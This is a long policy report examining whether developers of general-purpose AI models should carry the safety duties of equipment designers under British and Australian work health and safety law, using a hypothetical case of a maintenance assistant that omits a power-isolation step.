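# Should developers of general-purpose AI models carry the safety duties of equipment designers?

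## Upstream safety duties and the AI supply chain

Work health and safety law requires businesses to protect people from injury and illness arising from work. The main duty falls on the business that carries out the work, usually an employer. Britain, Australia and some other countries also put duties on businesses that design, make, import or supply the things people use at work. In Australia these are called "upstream duties", a term used in *Model Work Health and Safety (WHS) Laws*, a set of slides from Safe Work Australia, the national agency that develops safety policy. For example, a company that builds an industrial press must, within reason, make it safe to operate, and must give buyers the information they need to operate it safely. If it fails, it commits an offence, even if none of its own staff work in the buyer's factory.

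A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other companies build it into many different products. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, rarely meets the workers who rely on those products, but its training choices affect how the products behave. One view is that developers should owe those workers roughly what equipment designers owe the people who use their machines. Another is that the duty should stay with the businesses that use AI in their own work, because they know the job and the people doing it. A third is that developers should face a different rule, such as strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without anyone having to prove that it was careless.

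### From the Robens report to the 1974 Act

In the 1960s Britain had several safety statutes and separate bodies to administer them. In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system. The committee's report came out on 19 July 1972. A minister told the Commons that day that the committee wanted a single framework of legislation and one national authority (Hansard, 1972).

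The "most fundamental conclusion" of Lord Robens's committee (1972), in *Safety and Health at Work*, was that there were "severe practical limits" on what outside agencies could achieve through negative regulation. The committee wanted "a more effectively self-regulating system", in which the people who create risks take charge of them. It also thought that few safety offences were clear-cut and that preparing cases took up inspectors' time, so it recommended criminal proceedings only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused serious injury or could have.

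Two years later Parliament passed Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* credits the report with the Act and with the two bodies that followed it, the Health and Safety Commission and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The Act sets broad duties and has few detailed rules about particular machines. Most of these duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means roughly what a business can reasonably do after weighing the risk against the cost and difficulty of reducing it. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2016), a history of the Robens philosophy, describes the result as a new and more flexible system of regulation.

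The Robens committee had given "Design and manufacture" only a few pages, among its additional comments on particular topics. In the Act the subject got a section of its own. Section 6 applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. That person must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article's design and construction make it safe for people at work to set, use, clean or maintain. The same person must do the testing this requires, give buyers adequate information about the article's use and the conditions for using it safely, and send revised information if a serious risk comes to light later. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out any research necessary to discover risks and to reduce them. (Much of this wording dates from a 1987 amendment.)

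Section 6 also limits the duty to "matters within his control", and a court must disregard risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. However, an importer cannot escape the duty because a foreign manufacturer controlled the design, since the Act treats what the foreign firm did as the importer's responsibility.

In the United States, by contrast, the federal workplace safety statute puts its duties on employers, and other branches of law govern equipment makers.

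### The duties in the Australian model Act

Australia's upstream duties go further than Britain's, at least on paper. The main text is Safe Work Australia's *Model Work Health and Safety Bill* (2025), a template with no legal force of its own. The federal government and every state and territory except Victoria have enacted versions of it, and Victoria has its own Act from 2004.

The primary duty, in section 19, binds any "person conducting a business or undertaking" (PCBU), which includes companies, partnerships, charities with staff and self-employed people. A PCBU must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health and safety of the workers it engages and of any others whose work it influences or directs. It must also ensure that its work does not put other people at risk. Among other things, the section requires safe plant (the Act's word for machinery, equipment, appliances,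 tools and their components), safe systems of work, and whatever information, training, instruction or supervision people need for their protection.

Then come the five upstream duties, in sections 22 to 26. The first four have nearly the same text, once each for designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers. They cover plant, substances and structures, and they apply wherever it is reasonable to expect that someone will use the thing at a workplace. Each of the four must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the thing is without risks to several groups of people:

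- those who use it at a workplace for a purpose for which someone designed or made it;
- those who do foreseeable things around it, such as assembling, cleaning or repairing it;
- those who happen to be nearby.

The first of these sits awkwardly with a product that its maker offers for almost any purpose.

Each of the four must also ensure that testing is carried out, though importers and suppliers need not repeat tests that others have done. Each must pass on information about purposes, test results and conditions of safe use. The fifth duty, in section 26, is narrower because it covers only how businesses install, construct or commission plant or structures.

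A business in one of these roles can take on another. The Act defines design to include redesigning something or modifying a design. Safe Work Australia warns in its guidance that an owner who modifies its own plant may take on the duties of a designer and a manufacturer on top of its existing ones.

Because so many businesses hold duties over one machine, sections 13 to 17 of the Act set rules for overlap. Nobody can transfer a duty to someone else. One business can have several duties, and several businesses can have the same duty at once, in which case each must meet the full standard whatever the others do. Section 16 ties what each must do to its "capacity to influence and control the matter". This includes control the business would have had if it had not signed it away, so a business cannot reduce its duty by giving up control in a contract. Section 17 requires a business to eliminate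 a risk if that is reasonably practicable, and otherwise to minimise it.

Under section 272 of the Australian law, a contract term that purports to limit a duty or pass it to another party is void. In Britain, section 6 of the 1974 Act relieves a supplier of the main safety duty, to whatever extent is reasonable given the terms, if its customer undertakes in writing to take specified safety steps. An AI developer that wanted its customers to do the safety work would have some room to arrange that under the British model and very little under the Australian one.

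### Offences and penalties

Breaching any of these duties is a crime, and the model Act sorts offences into categories by seriousness. Failing to comply with the duty is enough for a Category 3 offence. The offence is Category 2 if the failure exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury or illness. Category 1 also requires gross negligence or recklessness, and an individual convicted of it can go to prison for up to ten years.

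Maximum fines vary considerably across the country. The table gives the figures for companies. Except for the federal row, they come from Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional Comparison Table* (2026), which is current to 1 August 2026. The federal row comes from *Increased WHS Act monetary penalties for 2026–27* (2026), a notice from the federal regulator, Comcare.

| Jurisdiction | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
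|---|---|---|---|
| Federal (Commonwealth) | $17.72 million | $2.47 million | $827,000 |
| Australian Capital Territory | $12.32 million | $2.47 million | $827,000 |
| New South Wales | $11.61 million | $2.33 million | $779,000 |
| Western Australia | $3.5 million | $1.8 million | $570,000 |
| Queensland, South Australia, Tasmania, Northern Territory | $3 million | $1.5 million | $500,000 |

The federal Act mainly covers federal bodies and certain licensed companies, so the largest figure does not reflect what an ordinary private business faces. A Brisbane firm comes under Queensland law, where the maximum fine is $3 million even for reckless conduct. Industrial manslaughter, which requires a death, is a separate and more serious offence, with maximum company fines of between $10 million and $20 million in the jurisdictions that follow the model Act.

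Two other provisions would interest a large technology company. Section 27 requires a company's officers to exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its duties, and a court can convict an officer whether or not it convicts the company. Section 272A makes it an offence to insure against these fines, though Tasmania and the Northern Territory have left that section out.

None of the three categories requires an injury, except in Western Australia, where the Category 1 offence requires conduct that caused death or serious injury. Category 2 requires exposure to a risk, and Category 3 does not require even that. British law does not require an injury either. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales, says, "The offence is in creating a risk of harm." Its guideline covers breaches of the employer's duties, but section 6 has the same form. It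 imposes a duty to ensure that an article will be safe and does not mention injury. British fines for these offences have no upper limit. The guideline's ranges go up to £10 million for a large organisation, and a judge may go beyond them for a very large one.

A regulator can, in principle, act against the maker of a dangerous machine before the first accident. Inspectors can also issue improvement notices, which order a business to fix a problem, and prohibition notices, which order it to stop an activity. Ignoring either is itself an offence.

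### No right to sue

These duties give an injured worker very little directly. Under section 267 of the model Act, nobody can sue for a breach of them. The Act's exceptions concern other matters, such as discrimination against workers who raise safety issues. Section 47 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* likewise bars civil claims for breaches of sections 2 to 7, which include the section 6 duties of designers and suppliers. In 2013 Parliament extended the bar to breaches of British safety regulations, unless other regulations make them actionable.

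Both statutes preserve any rights the worker has under other law. HSE's *Health and safety at work* (2024) explains that a regulator may act under criminal law and that the person affected may separately claim compensation under civil law, in which HSE has no role. Any fine goes to the state, and in practice an injured Australian worker would normally turn to the workers' compensation scheme and perhaps sue whoever was careless for negligence.

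Upstream safety duties aim to prevent harm and are backed by criminal penalties. Extending them to AI developers would give regulators rules to enforce and developers a reason to reduce risks in advance. Much of the appeal of strict liability is that it would make developers compensate victims, which these duties alone would not do.

### Developers, integrators and deployers

The press maker sells a finished machine to a factory, but AI products usually reach a workplace by a longer route. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) traces that route from the developer, through one or more firms that adapt the model to a specific use, to the organisation that uses the product, and then to a person who is affected by the result but had no part in producing it. This report calls the firm that builds a product on someone else's model the integrator, and the business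 that uses the product in its own work the deployer, though the paper uses other names for these roles. The paper covers online platforms, data protection, finance and the EU's AI Act, but its description of who knows what carries over to workplace safety fairly easily. Microsoft, which sells products at several points in this chain, helped to fund the paper.

The developer knows the model best. It has its own test results and a record of known failures, and it chooses the training data, the training methods and the limits on what the model will do. It can fix a fault in a new version, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw an old one. But a developer may have thousands of integrators as customers, and, as Reed and colleagues point out, it does not know how people will use the model.

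Integrators sit in between. They pick the model, write the standing instructions that go to it with every request, and decide which reference documents it can draw on. They can also add checks and warnings around its answers, and some train the model further on their own data. They can test the finished product on the kinds of job they sell it for. But according to Reed and colleagues, integrators are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, even though they make the adaptations for the settings where harm occurs. They know little about the model itself beyond what they learn from their own tests and the developer's documentation.

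The deployer understands the actual job best. It knows the machines on site, the experience of its staff and the shortcuts they take on a busy day. It decides whether to use the product and for which tasks, and it controls training, supervision and ordinary safety procedures. But it usually cannot change the model, and it may not know about weaknesses that the developer found long ago.

Reed and colleagues give several reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the business at the end of the chain. Upstream companies may withhold what they know, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, or may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also come from the way the parts interact and appear only when the finished product is used. They conclude that the business at the end should remain the primary responsible actor, but that rules should also reach upstream companies according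 to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

Section 16 of the model Act already does something close to this for physical equipment. It explicitly measures responsibility by control, and the Act's definition of "reasonably practicable" takes account of what a business knows or ought reasonably to know. It is unsettled whether the Act's wording covers software.

### An example: the maintenance assistant

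A hypothetical example helps distinguish the roles. A software firm builds a maintenance assistant for repair businesses. Instead of training its own model, the firm pays a developer for access to a general-purpose model that runs on the developer's servers. The firm writes instructions telling the model to answer as a maintenance guide and connects it to a library of manufacturers' manuals. A repair company subscribes and gives the assistant to its technicians on tablets.

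A technician in the repair company's workshop has to replace the control board in a packaging machine. She has not worked on that model before, so she asks the assistant for the procedure. It gives her a clear numbered list, and every step in it is correct. But the list omits the step that should come first, which is to isolate the machine from its power supply by switching the supply off, locking the switch and checking that no voltage remains. She follows the list, touches a live part, and goes to hospital with an electric shock and a serious burn to her hand.

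The developer, the software firm (the integrator) and the repair company (the deployer) each contributed to the technician's injury. The repair company's position is the clearest. It owes her the primary duty, including a safe system of work, and cannot transfer that duty to the software firm by contract. It must also notify the regulator, because the model Act makes a serious injury arising from its business a notifiable incident. If a court finds that it failed in its duty and exposed her to a risk of serious injury, it has committed at least a Category 2 offence.

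The company could have committed that offence weeks earlier. Suppose other technicians had already asked for the same procedure, received the same list, and cut the power out of habit. Nobody was hurt, but if the company was giving its staff an unsafe procedure that it could reasonably have caught, it was putting less experienced technicians at risk the whole time.

The technician can claim workers' compensation and may have a negligence claim against one or more of the three companies, but she cannot sue any of them merely for breaching the safety Act.

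The cause of the missing step is hard to determine. Perhaps the model tends to drop steps when it condenses long documents, which the developer could have found in testing. Perhaps the software firm told it to keep every answer under ten steps. The manual may also have contributed, if it put power isolation in a general safety chapter at the front and the product only ever passed the model the pages about the control board. Nobody can tell from the answer on the tablet which of these happened, and the repair company has no access to the records that would show it.

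## Whether existing safety law already covers AI models

If Australia's model Act already binds AI developers, a regulator investigating the technician's burn could demand answers from the developer. Safe Work Australia comes close to the view that it does. Its July 2026 guidance on AI and digital technologies at work, which Food Processing reported on 28 July in *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*, is mostly for businesses that use AI. They must work out how the technology might affect health and safety, including psychological health, reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and consult workers before bringing it in.

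In Safe Work Australia's view, the model laws put duties on the designers of these products too. To meet the design duty, they must decide what a product is for and what its limits are, identify hazards, and then control the risks. Designers must also tell the businesses that use their products what hazards they found, what they did about them, and what the user still needs to do.

The agency does not cite a section of the Act for any of this or explain how the law classifies an AI product. It also does not distinguish developers from integrators, although both design something. It points out that it is not a regulator, and its guidance cannot create a duty that the Act does not contain. An approved code of practice has more weight, because a court may rely on one when deciding what was reasonably practicable. To convict a developer of breaching a designer's duty, a prosecutor would have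 to show that the developer falls within the words of the statute.

### Plant, structures and substances

The upstream duties apply to three kinds of thing, which section 4 of the model Act defines as follows:

- "Plant" includes any machinery, equipment, appliance, container, implement or tool, any component of those things, and anything fitted or connected to them.
- "Structure" means anything that is constructed, whether fixed or moveable, temporary or permanent. The Act's examples include buildings, masts, towers, pipelines and underground works.
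- "Substance" means any natural or artificial substance in the form of a solid, liquid, gas or vapour.

An AI model is plainly not a substance. A court would also be unlikely to treat one as a structure, even if developers can be said to "construct" models, because every example in that definition is a physical thing, such as a pipeline. The definition of "plant" gives slightly more support to the argument that the law covers models, because it uses "includes" before its list, while the other two definitions use "means". Courts usually read "includes" as leaving a definition open, so the absence of software from the list does not rule models out.

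The British duty applies to an "article for use at work". Section 53 of the 1974 Act defines this as plant designed for people to use at work, whether or not they are the only users, and any article designed as a component of such plant. "Plant" includes any machinery, equipment or appliance, but the definition lacks the Australian phrase "anything fitted or connected". It covers products that people also use at home, which suits a general-purpose model. But whether something counts as a component depends on what its maker designed it for, and a developer could say that it never designed its model as a component of workplace equipment in particular. That answer would not work in Australia, where it is enough that a designer could reasonably expect someone to use the thing at a workplace.

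### Software in a machine, on a tablet and over the internet

The case for counting software is strongest when it controls a machine. Suppose the maker of the packaging machine installs a controller that uses an AI model to decide when a mechanical arm moves. The machine is plant, and its maker cannot make it safe without considering the program that drives the arm. The firm that wrote the program may well owe a duty of its own, because the definition of plant covers components as well as whole machines. It would be strange to count a set of relays as a component but exclude code that does the same job. The Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety (Managing Risks of Plant in the Workplace) Code* (2016) repeats the wording about components and things fitted or connected. The Act's purpose also supports this reading, since section 3 requires courts to have regard to the principle that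 workers should get the highest level of protection that is reasonably practicable.

The maintenance assistant is a harder case because it controls nothing. It runs on a tablet, and Safe Work Australia lists computers as examples of plant, alongside cranes and forklifts. A regulator could argue that the app is a component of the tablet, since the tablet is useless without software. The same argument would extend to the model if its developer had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the software firm had put a copy on each tablet.

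In the example, though, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the tablet sends it a question over the internet and gets text back. Read literally, "connected to" might cover that, but that reading would also cover every website a worker opens and make each publisher a designer of plant. A court would probably want a narrower reading, since "fitted or connected" more naturally describes a hose or a trailer.

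The supplier's duty fits AI models even less well. Under section 6 of the model Act, supply occurs when possession passes, and a customer doesn't take possession of a model that runs on someone else's servers. In Britain, supply means sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase, and a subscription to an online service is not obviously any of these.

A designer's duty does not depend on anything being supplied, which may be why the agency wrote about designers. But its summary is less precise than the statute. Section 22 requires a designer to give safety information to whoever receives the design to carry it out, typically a manufacturer. Other people, including those who will use the plant, are entitled to it on request, so a repair company that never asked would have less of a claim than the guidance suggests.

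An AI assistant could be unsafe plant even if it only gives advice. A gas detector only displays a reading, yet one that reads zero in a room full of gas is unsafe plant by any ordinary understanding. A developer could object that the packaging machine injured the technician while the tablet only showed her some words, and that nobody thinks the author of a bad repair manual has designed unsafe plant. But workers rely on the assistant as a piece of equipment on the job, as they do on the detector, and they don't rely on a manual in that way. Unlike a hosted model, however, the detector is a physical object.

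Developers could also point to the Australian Consumer Law, which Parliament passed in 2010 and which expressly includes computer software in its definition of goods. The drafters of the model Act were working at about the same time and did not add software to their definition of plant. Because breaching the duty is a crime, a developer could also ask the court to resolve any real doubt in its favour, though Australian courts treat that rule as a last resort.

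No court in either country appears to have decided whether software by itself, let alone an AI model, is "plant" or an "article for use at work". Judges have considered similar questions in sales disputes. The English Court of Appeal suggested in *St Albans v ICL* (1996) that a disk carrying a program is goods but the program itself is not. In *Gammasonics v Comrad* (2010), the New South Wales Supreme Court held that downloaded software was not goods under the state's sale of goods legislation. Neither decision binds a court reading a safety statute with a different purpose, but both show that judges have been reluctant to treat software itself as a physical object.

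The law firm HSF Kramer cited no ruling in its July 2026 overview of AI and Australian safety law, and it left open how far a business may rely on its AI provider's expertise. It also reported that Safe Work Australia had called for clearer definitions of who is responsible when AI contributes to a safety breach. Earlier, a Senate committee on AI had urged the government to expand safety law to cover AI risks at work, according to HRD's *Unions express support for Senate report's recommendations*. A House committee had also found gaps in regulatory frameworks and workplace protections (Medianet, 2025). Both committees focused largely on employers, so their findings offer little guidance on how a court would treat a designer.

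On the text alone, software inside a machine probably counts as plant, and an app on a device is arguable. A hosted general-purpose model is the least likely of the three to count, and most businesses get the strongest models as hosted services.

### The duty not to put others at risk

Section 19(2) of the model Act, which is part of the primary duty, requires a business to ensure, within reason, that its work does not put other people at risk. This rule applies whether or not the work involves equipment or any other thing. Section 3 of the British Act similarly requires employers to conduct their undertakings so that they do not expose people outside their employment to risk. Training, testing, releasing and running a model are all part of a developer's work, and the technician is one of the "other people".

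British courts have read section 3 broadly. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), a case about legionella bacteria in a museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove only a possibility of danger to the public, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords upheld a chemical company's conviction after a contractor's employee was burned while repairing a tank at its plant. The Lords said that whether an activity is part of a company's undertaking is a question of fact in each case.

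*R v Mara* (1987) is a closer parallel to AI. A cleaning company left its machines at a supermarket and let the store's staff use them. One of the staff died of an electric shock from a machine with a damaged cable while none of the cleaners was working. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the company's director, because the company was conducting its undertaking when it made the machines available. A developer that runs a model on its own servers resembles the cleaning company in one important way, since it keeps control of something that other firms' workers use every day. The comparison is weaker for a developer that publishes its model's weights and has no further role.

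One objection is that the machine in *Mara* was a physical object with a physical defect. The Australian wording may also be narrower than the British, because the risk must come from *work* done in the business. A developer could say that its own work was harmless and that the risk arose later, when an integrator wrote poor instructions and a repair company relied on the result. It could add that Parliament wrote separate, detailed duties for designers and suppliers, which would have little purpose if section 19(2) already covered everything they do.

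That last argument is not very strong, because the Act allows one business to hold several duties. The argument about where the risk arose is better, but much of it concerns how much a developer must do, which depends on how much control it has, rather than whether it has a duty. If a developer knew that its model often left safety steps out of procedures, and kept selling it for technical work without a warning, a prosecutor would have a respectable case under section 19(2).

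An AI developer's primary duty to workers under section 19(1) would not cover the technician. The duty extends to workers whose activities a business "influences or directs", and an AI assistant does influence what a technician does. But it protects those workers only while they are at work in that business, and the technician was at work in the repair company's business.

The general duty protects customers and passers-by as well as workers, so if it covered the maintenance assistant, it might also cover a bad recipe from a chatbot. Regulators have already raised concerns about the scope of their responsibility for "other persons" and about being expected to investigate, according to the March summary of consultation in Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026). Some participants also complained that people were using safety law for problems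 with only a tenuous link to work. A regulator with limited staff may decide not to test section 19(2) on an AI developer, even if the wording would support doing so.

### Western Australia's duty on safety services

Section 26A of Western Australia's 2020 Act imposes a duty that the model Act lacks. It requires businesses that provide services relating to work health and safety to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that those services do not put people at a workplace at risk when the services are used as intended. The duty covers, for example, a consultant who writes a traffic plan for a warehouse.

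The national review that preceded the model Act proposed duties for safety service providers. Safety Solutions' *National OHS Review Report released* lists them alongside designers, manufacturers and suppliers. Governments then left safety service providers out of the model Act.

Because this duty concerns services, it avoids the argument about plant. A firm that sells an AI tool for writing risk assessments or checking whether a worksite plan is safe would probably fall within it, even if the tool ran entirely on remote servers. The maintenance assistant is a less clear case, since its main purpose is to help people repair machines, though a correct repair procedure has to include the safety steps. The developer of the underlying model is even less likely to be covered, because a model is not a safety service merely because it can answer questions about safety among thousands of other subjects.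 The duty would therefore cover some integrators but very few developers, unless they marketed their models for safety work.

Western Australia's service-provider duty may not last in its present form, or it may spread to other jurisdictions. Hall & Wilcox's *Will WA's Work Health and Safety laws achieve greater harmony* describes the first five-yearly review of the state's Act, which was running alongside the national review. Safe Work Australia reported mixed views on the duty in the national consultation.

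### New South Wales and digital work systems

New South Wales has gone furthest in writing AI into safety law by name. Its Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026, which received assent on 18 February, defines a "digital work system" as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. An earlier version of the definition also listed software, but NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the text that the lower house sent to the upper house, does not. The bill gives no reason for the change. The most likely one is that "software" would have covered word processors and nearly everything else on an office computer. The definition is still very wide, and a rostering spreadsheet with a few formulas could count as an algorithm.

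The Act adds two main duties. New section 19(3)(c1) makes clear that the primary duty includes ensuring, so far as is reasonably practicable, that a business's use of digital work systems does not put workers at risk. New section 21A deals with systems that allocate work, such as software that assigns deliveries to drivers. In the bill as it left the lower house, a business had to consider whether such a system creates any of these risks:

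- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination.

Both duties fall on the business that uses the system. In the maintenance example, section 19(3)(c1) would apply to the repair company, which already owed the technician a duty to provide safe systems of work. Section 21A would apply only if the assistant also handed out jobs. Neither section gives the developer or the software firm a new duty for products that their customers use, and the definition does not change the meaning of "plant" in the upstream sections. Little follows from this omission, because the legislation targets things like punishing schedules and constant tracking, which legislators can address without taking a position on designers.

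Under the Act, union officials who hold safety entry permits will be able to require reasonable help to access and inspect a business's digital work systems, including AI, when they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. This power, too, covers only the business using the system. A repair company could show an official the assistant and perhaps a log of past answers, but not the developer's test results, because it does not have them.

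None of this was in force by the middle of 2026. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, the only provisions that took effect immediately concerned the guidelines that the regulator must write about the new inspection power. The rest start by proclamation after the regulator publishes those guidelines. In July, HSF Kramer still described the duty on work allocation as impending.

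### The British regulator's position

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of Britain's safety law, says that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 sets goals without prescribing methods, and therefore applies to whatever technology a workplace uses, including AI. It expects businesses to assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. It wants businesses eventually to manage AI like any other risk.

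HSE's account of the supply side is more ambiguous. It says its tasks include regulating AI "in design, manufacture and supply" where the end product is workplace equipment. That could mean AI built into a machine, AI that an engineer uses to design one, or both. HSE ties this work to its role as a market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products on sale meet product safety rules. It does not refer to section 6 of the 1974 Act here or say whether a general-purpose model sold on its own is a product for use at work.

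HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. It is also working with the Office for Product Safety and Standards on a review of product safety law that includes AI. If that review leads to new rules for AI products, those rules may settle the legal duties of some AI companies without a court ruling on the meaning of "article".

According to HSE, the central principle of safety law is that those who create risks are best placed to control them. This seems to favour duties on developers, but in its statements on AI, HSE applies the principle mostly to the businesses that bring the technology into a workplace.

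### The Best Practice Review

Safe Work Australia's review of the model work health and safety (WHS) laws was an obvious opportunity to clarify the Australian position. The review began consulting in September 2025, held more than 100 meetings, and received 118 written responses and over 900 survey responses. Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws* reports that one of the main messages was that emerging risks, including digital work and AI, need more attention.

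Most of the discussion was about employers and platforms. Some unions and safety professionals wanted to change the duties to deal with digital labour platforms, and opinion was divided on the New South Wales approach. Industry groups asked for guidance on how safety principles apply to "increasingly complex contractual chains". The request was general, but the phrase describes the AI supply chain well. Many participants were unhappy that states were amending their own Acts without national agreement. Some regulators replied that states acted alone largely because the national process was slow.

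The final report came out on 19 October 2026. The reviewers called for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' press release *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). The strategy would address workplace surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control over their jobs, all of which arise mainly from the way an employer uses a system. The release does not mention any recommendation to extend or clarify the upstream duties for AI. It focuses on the parts unions care about most, so the report itself may go further on designers.

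A strategy would not change anyone's legal duties. To change them, ministers would have to agree on amendments to the model Act, and each parliament would then have to adopt them. New South Wales law already requires the state's minister to review its digital work provisions if Safe Work Australia develops model laws on substantially the same subject, and to consider whether the national version protects workers better.

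## The case for a safety duty on model developers

Ministers could end the argument about "plant" by amending the model Act to plainly cover general-purpose models. To persuade them, supporters would have to show that a duty on developers would prevent harm that the existing duty on deployers cannot.

### Who wants developers to do more

Many people want AI developers to take more responsibility for harm, but few have asked for the duty that safety law puts on equipment designers. Safe Work Australia comes closest, because its July guidance treats designers of AI as already having that duty.

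Martin Hilbert (2026), a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, points out in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that people make deliberate choices at every stage of building and running an AI system, and argues that they should answer for those choices. He compares the process to a village raising a child and writes that "everyone in that village bears a duty of care". But he is mainly writing about American lawsuits, where courts decide who pays after someone is harmed. Reed and colleagues also want rules that reach developers, but they would leave the main responsibility with the business that uses the AI.

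Unions have concentrated on employers. In its *Submission by the Australian Council of Trade Unions* (2025) to the Best Practice Review, the ACTU argued that a code of practice on AI would not be enough and that the Act or regulations should cover AI explicitly. It listed AI alongside workplace surveillance and automated decision-making, and none of its 26 recommendations mentions the companies that train models. But it also recommended that registered unions be able to prosecute safety offences, which could matter to developers because a union might be more willing than a regulator to pay for a test case.

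The law firm Allens gives its clients related advice in *Applying WHS principles to the regulation of AI in the workplace*, where Betzien, Rountree and colleagues suggest that businesses may sometimes need to move accountability for safety from the shop floor to software managers, who can control some AI risks during programming. They are discussing roles within one business, but the reasoning applies just as well when the programmers work for another company. Together, these reasons make a better case for a designer's duty than any one source makes alone.

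### Control and knowledge

The case starts from the claim that developers make some choices that nobody can easily undo later. Hilbert divides the making of an AI system into layers. First, someone chooses the objective, the measure of success that training pushes the system towards. The developer then selects the model's data and design, and refines its behaviour using people's judgments of its answers. Another company then writes instructions and adds safeguards, and finally a user types a question. Hilbert holds the people behind the first two layers responsible for the system's basic capabilities, tendencies and known ways of failing.

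One of his examples is an American tool that hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. A hospital could not have fixed this by using the tool carefully, because the fault was in what the designers chose to predict.

Firms that build on general-purpose models can correct for some of their flaws. If a model tends to drop steps when it condenses a long document, a firm that uses it to build a maintenance assistant can, and probably should, add a check that every repair procedure starts with isolating the power. But the firm has to know about the tendency first, and its check will catch only the omissions it thought of.

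Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, cited by Reed and colleagues, argue that accountability makes sense only where the same party both knows of a risk and can control it. A developer that hosts its own model often knows of the model's general faults and can control them, but it has much less knowledge of, and control over, how a repair company uses the product. Their principle therefore supports a duty limited to the model's own faults and whatever else the developer can influence. Section 16 of the model Act would set roughly the same limit.

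Small deployers are also badly placed to find rare faults. Suppose the assistant leaves out the isolation step once in every 2,000 procedures. A repair company whose technicians ask for ten procedures a week would expect to see the fault about once in four years. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company would have to check about 6,000 procedures, more than eleven years of its ordinary use. A developer can generate that many procedures quickly, although checking them takes longer.

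If 1,000 repair companies each ran the same test, they would check six million procedures to learn what they could have learned from one test by the developer. The model Act already lets importers and suppliers avoid such duplication by relying on testing that others have done. But the developer's test would not replace a test of the finished product, because the rate at which the assistant drops steps also depends on the software firm's instructions and on which manual pages the product retrieves. The developer's test would save the most work on faults that turn up in every product built on the model.

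Correcting a fault is also cheaper upstream, because every customer of a hosted model gets the improvement without having to discover the problem.

### Harms that are rare or hard to trace

Some harms are visible only to a company with a very large number of users. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that comes to about 630,000 people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. But a single employer or doctor would be unlikely to notice a pattern, so a duty to look for such patterns and act on them is of little use unless it falls on the company that can see them.

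Tracing a particular injury to a particular choice is harder still. Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the damage. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former government adviser, considered this problem when designing rules for social media. They write in *Online harm reduction* (2019) that under a general duty that a regulator enforces, "the issue of causation in the instance of a particular individual falls away".

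That would help in the case of the injured technician, where the cause of the missing step was unclear. A prosecutor relying on a designer's duty would not have to establish the cause. It could be enough to prove that the developer had skipped reasonably practicable testing, even if that testing would not have prevented her injury. The regulator could also have acted before she was hurt.

The prosecutor would still need evidence about what the developer did and what it could have done. Hilbert lists four gaps in existing American law, including the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model and harms that appear only after release. A preventive duty reduces the difficulty of proving fault, because a missing test is easier to prove than a flaw in the model's workings, but doesn't eliminate it.

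### Deaths from badly designed equipment

Australia has tried to measure how often equipment design contributes to deaths at work. In 2003 the National Occupational Health and Safety Commission (NOHSC), then the national policy body, commissioned a study from a team led by Flinders University. The team published its findings in a NOHSC report, *The role of design issues in work-related injuries in Australia 1997–2002* (2004), and in a journal article, *The Role of Design Issues in Work-Related Fatal Injury in Australia* (Driscoll, Harrison and colleagues, 2008).

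The researchers searched the national database of coroners' records and found 484 work-related deaths in the two years to June 2002, excluding Queensland, whose records they could not get. They set aside 274 deaths, mostly from road and air crashes and medical errors, and examined the remaining 210. They counted a death as design-related if the construction of the equipment or structure contributed meaningfully to it and someone could realistically have changed that construction.

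At least two researchers coded each case, working blind. They agreed on 83% of cases before discussing the rest, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Driscoll and colleagues concluded that design had definitely or probably contributed to 77 deaths (37%), including 24 of the 27 involving machinery and fixed plant.

Many of the faults were old and well known, such as tractors without rollover frames and machines without guards. In nine of the 77 cases, the problem was the lack of a residual current device, which cuts the power when current leaks. Engineers call these protections passive safety measures because they work without any action by the worker.

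The team also read descriptions of 2,705 serious injuries from workers' compensation claims and judged that design had contributed to at least 30% of them. The figure was 78% for cutting, slicing and sawing machines. This evidence is weaker because the injured worker or the employer wrote each description.

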